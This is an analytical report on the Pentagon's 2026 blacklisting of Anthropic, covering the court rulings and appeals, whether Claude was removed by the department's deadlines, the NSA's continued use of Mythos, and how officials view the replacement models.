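Lin made much the same distinction. The government has wide freedom when it acts as a customer, and both sides agreed that the department could choose its own AI supplier. The department could have let Anthropic's agreement expire or ended it in the usual way, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a weekly summary on the legal blog Notice & Comment, also contrasts winding down the relationship with what the department did.

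A government can choose its suppliers as other customers do, but it may not drop one simply to silence criticism. At the July 30 hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract only to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin wrote that the question had long been settled in law.

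That limit would have been hard to use against the removal. The Pentagon wanted a contract term that Anthropic would not accept but other companies would. This is an ordinary business reason to switch suppliers, and it would probably have been enough even if some officials also wanted to punish Anthropic.

The government had one reasonable argument for going beyond an ordinary cancellation. Ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from Maven, because Palantir supplied it there. Lin answered that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that ordinary contracting rules already restrict unsuitable subcontractors. The department could also have told Palantir which models it wanted, although doing so across thousands of contracts would have taken longer than issuing one designation.

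### What a win would have undone

If Anthropic had also won in Washington and neither designation had still been in force on September 1, the department would have had to let Anthropic compete for its contracts again, directly or as a subcontractor. It could no longer have used the 2018 law to make contractors search for Claude and report it. It would also have had to withdraw any order or contract clause that rested only on the designations, or find a new legal basis for it.

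A small contractor with Claude hidden in its search tool would have benefited immediately, because it could have stopped its inventory unless its customer wanted one for another reason. Anthropic would have gained even more, since it had told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

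Maven's users might not have noticed any change. The department would not have had to reinstall Claude, sign a new agreement with Anthropic or cancel its agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It could still have told Palantir to use other models. Even if officials had wanted Claude back, engineers would first have had to restore its connections and prompts.

A narrower win for Anthropic could have done even less to stop the removal. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found the government's procedure unfair but left the label in place while officials reconsidered it. If the court had found only that Anthropic wasn't given notice, it could have done the same, and the department could have heard Anthropic's objections while it finished removing Claude.

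The rulings would have had more effect if the judges had suspended the second designation in April. Contractors would then have had less reason to drop Claude, and the department would have had to justify each removal as an ordinary purchasing decision. Some offices might have waited to remove it. But Hegseth wanted Claude gone and controlled the budget, so a suspension would more likely have slowed the removal than stopped it.

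### Appeals after September

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a report from a small AI news site, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the court's decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

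Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The D.C. Circuit's September opinion lists 15 earlier outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and only Thayer's for the government. Outside support is a poor guide to who will win, since the majority had all those briefs and still ruled for the government.

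Morse predicts that the full court will take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings by smaller panels that had sided with the executive branch. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November.

The request does not suspend the designation, so contractors still have to comply with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require this, since it does not cover a contractor's work for other customers, but a company may find one rule for all its staff easier to enforce. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk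 and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The California case could still end differently. When Lin ruled in August, the government's appeal of her March injunction was on hold at the federal appeals court for the western states until the decision in Washington. If the western appeals court agreed with her about retaliation, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the same dispute, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to hear the case.

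## Was Claude gone by the deadline?

The Pentagon was still using Claude in classified work after its first two deadlines, August 27 and September 2, but it had nearly finished removing it by the last one, September 29. On October 5 it said it had stopped using Anthropic products. People who spoke to the BBC said Claude had still been in use the week before. Some use may have continued after the announcement, in contractors' software and in cyber defense work with Anthropic's Mythos models.

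### What officials said between August and November

In August, the military said that other models had almost completely replaced the government version of Claude and that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on The New York Times.

Emil Michael, the under secretary, gave the first figure on September 10. He told reporters that about 90 percent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said everything in Maven or otherwise involving Palantir had moved "months ago".

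On October 5, Hays and Bush (2026) reported in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* that the Pentagon said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Their sources said that Claude had been in use the week before, in Maven and in operations involving Iran. Six days later, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the replacement was done.

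On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Claude was not used for "war activities" or "supply chain activities". This was narrower than the October claim, which covered every Anthropic product and purpose. If the department had no Anthropic products left, Michael did not need to name particular activities. But he was speaking in an interview and may not have chosen his words carefully.

### The result against each deadline

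| Deadline | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | About 10 percent of the work remained two weeks later | Missed |
| September 2 | About 10 percent remained eight days later | Missed |
| September 29 | The department said six days later that it had stopped | Just met, or missed by a few days |

The April memo had restarted the 180 days, so the department's own offices had only the September deadline to meet. By the department's own account, though, the removal took longer than the "no more than six months" Hegseth had promised.

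The BBC's sources do not quite establish whether the department met the last deadline, September 29. October 5 was a Monday, so the week before began on September 28, and anyone who used Claude on September 28 or 29 was within the rules. The Taiwanese summary of the BBC's report puts the use as late as early October, which would mean the department missed the deadline by at least two days. Michael's target, the end of September, was a day after the deadline.

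Some accounts make the delay sound longer. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, says the removal was about two months late because Claude was built into several systems. That explanation is believable, but the length is wrong. The same article says the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, which is only about five weeks before October 5.

### What the 90 percent might count

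Vincent quotes Michael's rough estimate, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned", but the quotation does not include what the 90% refers to. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the same remarks, describes it as a share of the department's "classified AI workload". Different ways of measuring a workload can give very different estimates of how much was left.

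Suppose Maven had sent 900 of every 1,000 requests that went to Claude, and 50 smaller tools had sent the other 100. Moving Maven alone would have moved 90 percent of the requests but left the department with 50 tools to convert in less than three weeks, each possibly with its own prompts, tests and authorizing official. If Michael was counting tools instead, only about five were left, but they could have been the busiest.

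The figure also depends on whether it includes new work. Suppose 100 tasks ran on Claude in February, and by September the department has moved 60 of them and started 300 new tasks on ChatGPT and Grok. Claude now handles 40 of 400 tasks, or 10 percent, although 40 percent of its original work hasn't moved. The word "transitioned" suggests that Michael meant only work that had once run on Claude. But the Pentagon was adding models and users quickly in 2026, so if he meant other models' share of all classified AI work, new tasks could have helped bring the figure to 90 percent.

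His forecast for the rest of September was at least plausible. If the pace had been even since February 27, the department had moved a little under half a percent of the work a day, and it needed to move a little over half a percent a day to finish by September 29. That assumes the last tasks were no harder than the others, and organizations often leave the hardest ones until the end.

### Whether all of Maven had moved

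The statements conflict most directly over Maven. Michael said all of Maven had moved months before September, and the military had said much the same in August. But the BBC's sources said people were still using Claude in Maven at about the time of the last deadline.

Both sides could be right if they meant different things by "Maven". The system varies by location. Central Command, for example, has its own version with its own data sources, and engineers may have finished the switch at one headquarters before another. People also sometimes use "Maven" for either the Maven Smart System or the broader Project Maven.

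Alternatively, engineers may have made a different model the default in Maven but left Claude connected for a while. Maven's users had built many small functions of their own, and some may have kept calling Claude. Michael could then reasonably have said that the system had been moved, even if some analysts still used Claude every day through those functions.

Michael used the word "all" about Palantir's work as well as Maven, which is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. He had an interest in reporting a success. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and some people in the department had been unhappy about losing Claude, so the sources may not have been neutral either. But there were several of them, and a senior official is more likely to overlook a few leftover functions than several people are to be wrong about which program they are using. Most likely, Maven's main functions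 had moved off Claude by the summer, but a smaller part of the system had not.

The sources' claim about Iran is easier to reconcile with Michael's account, because the work the Pentagon had yet to move in September could have included work on Iran outside Maven. If so, both accounts can be true except for Michael's "all". On that reading, the Pentagon moved most of Maven early, used Claude for some remaining work until about the end of September, and had stopped by October 5.

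### Whether contractors had stopped

The department's October statement covered only its own use of Claude. Its spring orders had also applied to contractors' work on defense contracts, where removal was much less orderly.

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month the same companies learned that they could disregard those instructions for the time being, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026).

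This reversal matters more to the result than a few days' delay in September. It allowed companies that had not finished removing Claude to stop, about two weeks before the Air Force's deadline. Unless the Air Force renewed its demand, some of these companies may have kept Claude past all three of the department's deadlines. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation that covered contractors, which left the Pentagon free to insist on removal again.

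The reversal, like the six-month phase-out, is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's warnings about Anthropic's products, especially since it covered weapons software. The Air Force may have had a good practical reason to let its suppliers wait, such as the confusion over what the inventories should include.

Whether a contractor's use of Claude contradicts the October statement depends on where the software runs. If a company supplies an air base with a maintenance-record search tool that sends questions to Claude, the base is using an Anthropic product. If the company's engineers only use Claude at their own office to draft the tool's manual, the department can truthfully say that it doesn't use Claude. The spring orders covered both cases, so the department itself could have stopped using Claude without completing the removal it ordered.

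### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, so its use of Anthropic's Mythos models is the clearest reason not to take "ceased" literally. Sanger and colleagues report that the NSA still had permission to use the models in August, despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

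Beyond defensive work, the agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, according to current and former officials. Antipov writes that the agency had permission to experiment with several versions of the model and was looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos entirely to unilateral disarmament.

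On May 1, Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" while insisting that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Jain (2026), in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. The two positions are compatible if the risk lies in depending on Anthropic during combat, because an agency testing Mythos on a network loses only some time if the model refuses a request. They are harder to reconcile with the March memo, which ordered Anthropic's products out of all the department's systems and networks.

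Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The August accounts show that the agency kept working with the Mythos models.

The removal order would presumably have required an exemption for continued use after September 29. The agency had a reasonable case for one, because it was protecting military networks and its officials thought Mythos was much better than the alternatives. But the rule required that "no viable alternative" exist, and the work might still have been possible without Mythos, even if far more difficult.

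If the agency was still using Mythos on October 5, the department's statement was wrong, unless "Anthropic products" meant only Claude or the department didn't count experiments as use. Michael's November statement is harder to call wrong, because finding flaws in the Pentagon's own networks is not obviously a "war activity". Looking for weak points in Iran's infrastructure comes much closer to one, since the United States had gone to war with Iran that year.

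### Why Claude's return elsewhere does not settle it

By September, Anthropic's relations with the rest of the administration had improved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was back on side after a "kerfuffle". On September 3, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official had responded by reaffirming the blacklist.

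Michael made the same distinction a week later. According to Claims Journal, he said he was glad Anthropic had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon had been consistent about its own terms. A civilian agency's use of Claude therefore does not contradict the Pentagon's claim to have stopped using it.

In October, Michael told The Information that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Offices that had delayed removing Claude in the hope of a settlement now had little reason to keep it ready.

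### What users say about the new models

The most favorable accounts of the change on classified networks come from people responsible for it. Michael, for example, told reporters that the move away from Anthropic had "been great". Like Sankar, he is in a position to know how the change went, but he is unlikely to volunteer a failure.

정 reports that military use of OpenAI's tools has grown recently. This growth is weak evidence that people like the tools, because use of the remaining models would grow after Claude's removal even if everyone thought they were worse.

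Officials have been franker about GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal for unclassified work. At a defense conference in September, Vincent spoke to some who had access to it and did not want to be named. One used it for "anything I can" but admitted it was not perfect. This official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn how to use it. If other managers do the same, some of the portal's heavy use reflects their orders rather than enthusiasm.

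A second official, the one who got far more done at home with a paid Claude subscription, warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey". The portal had no API access, so the official's own programs could not send requests to the models.

This official's complaint about being unable to build agents is puzzling, because the department was already teaching people to build them. A photograph published with the article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force training sailors in Hawaii to do so in July. Perhaps the tools had not reached every user, or perhaps this official wanted agents that could also work in programs outside the portal, such as email.

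These comments are not evidence that the classified replacements are worse than Claude. GenAI.mil had never offered Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok had been available there for less than two weeks when the officials spoke. The unhappy official was also comparing whole setups rather than models. ChatGPT and Claude would probably both have been just as frustrating without programming access or a connection to email.

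The removal order applied only to the department's systems and networks, so it did not cover the official's subscription. Staff could still pay for Claude at home.
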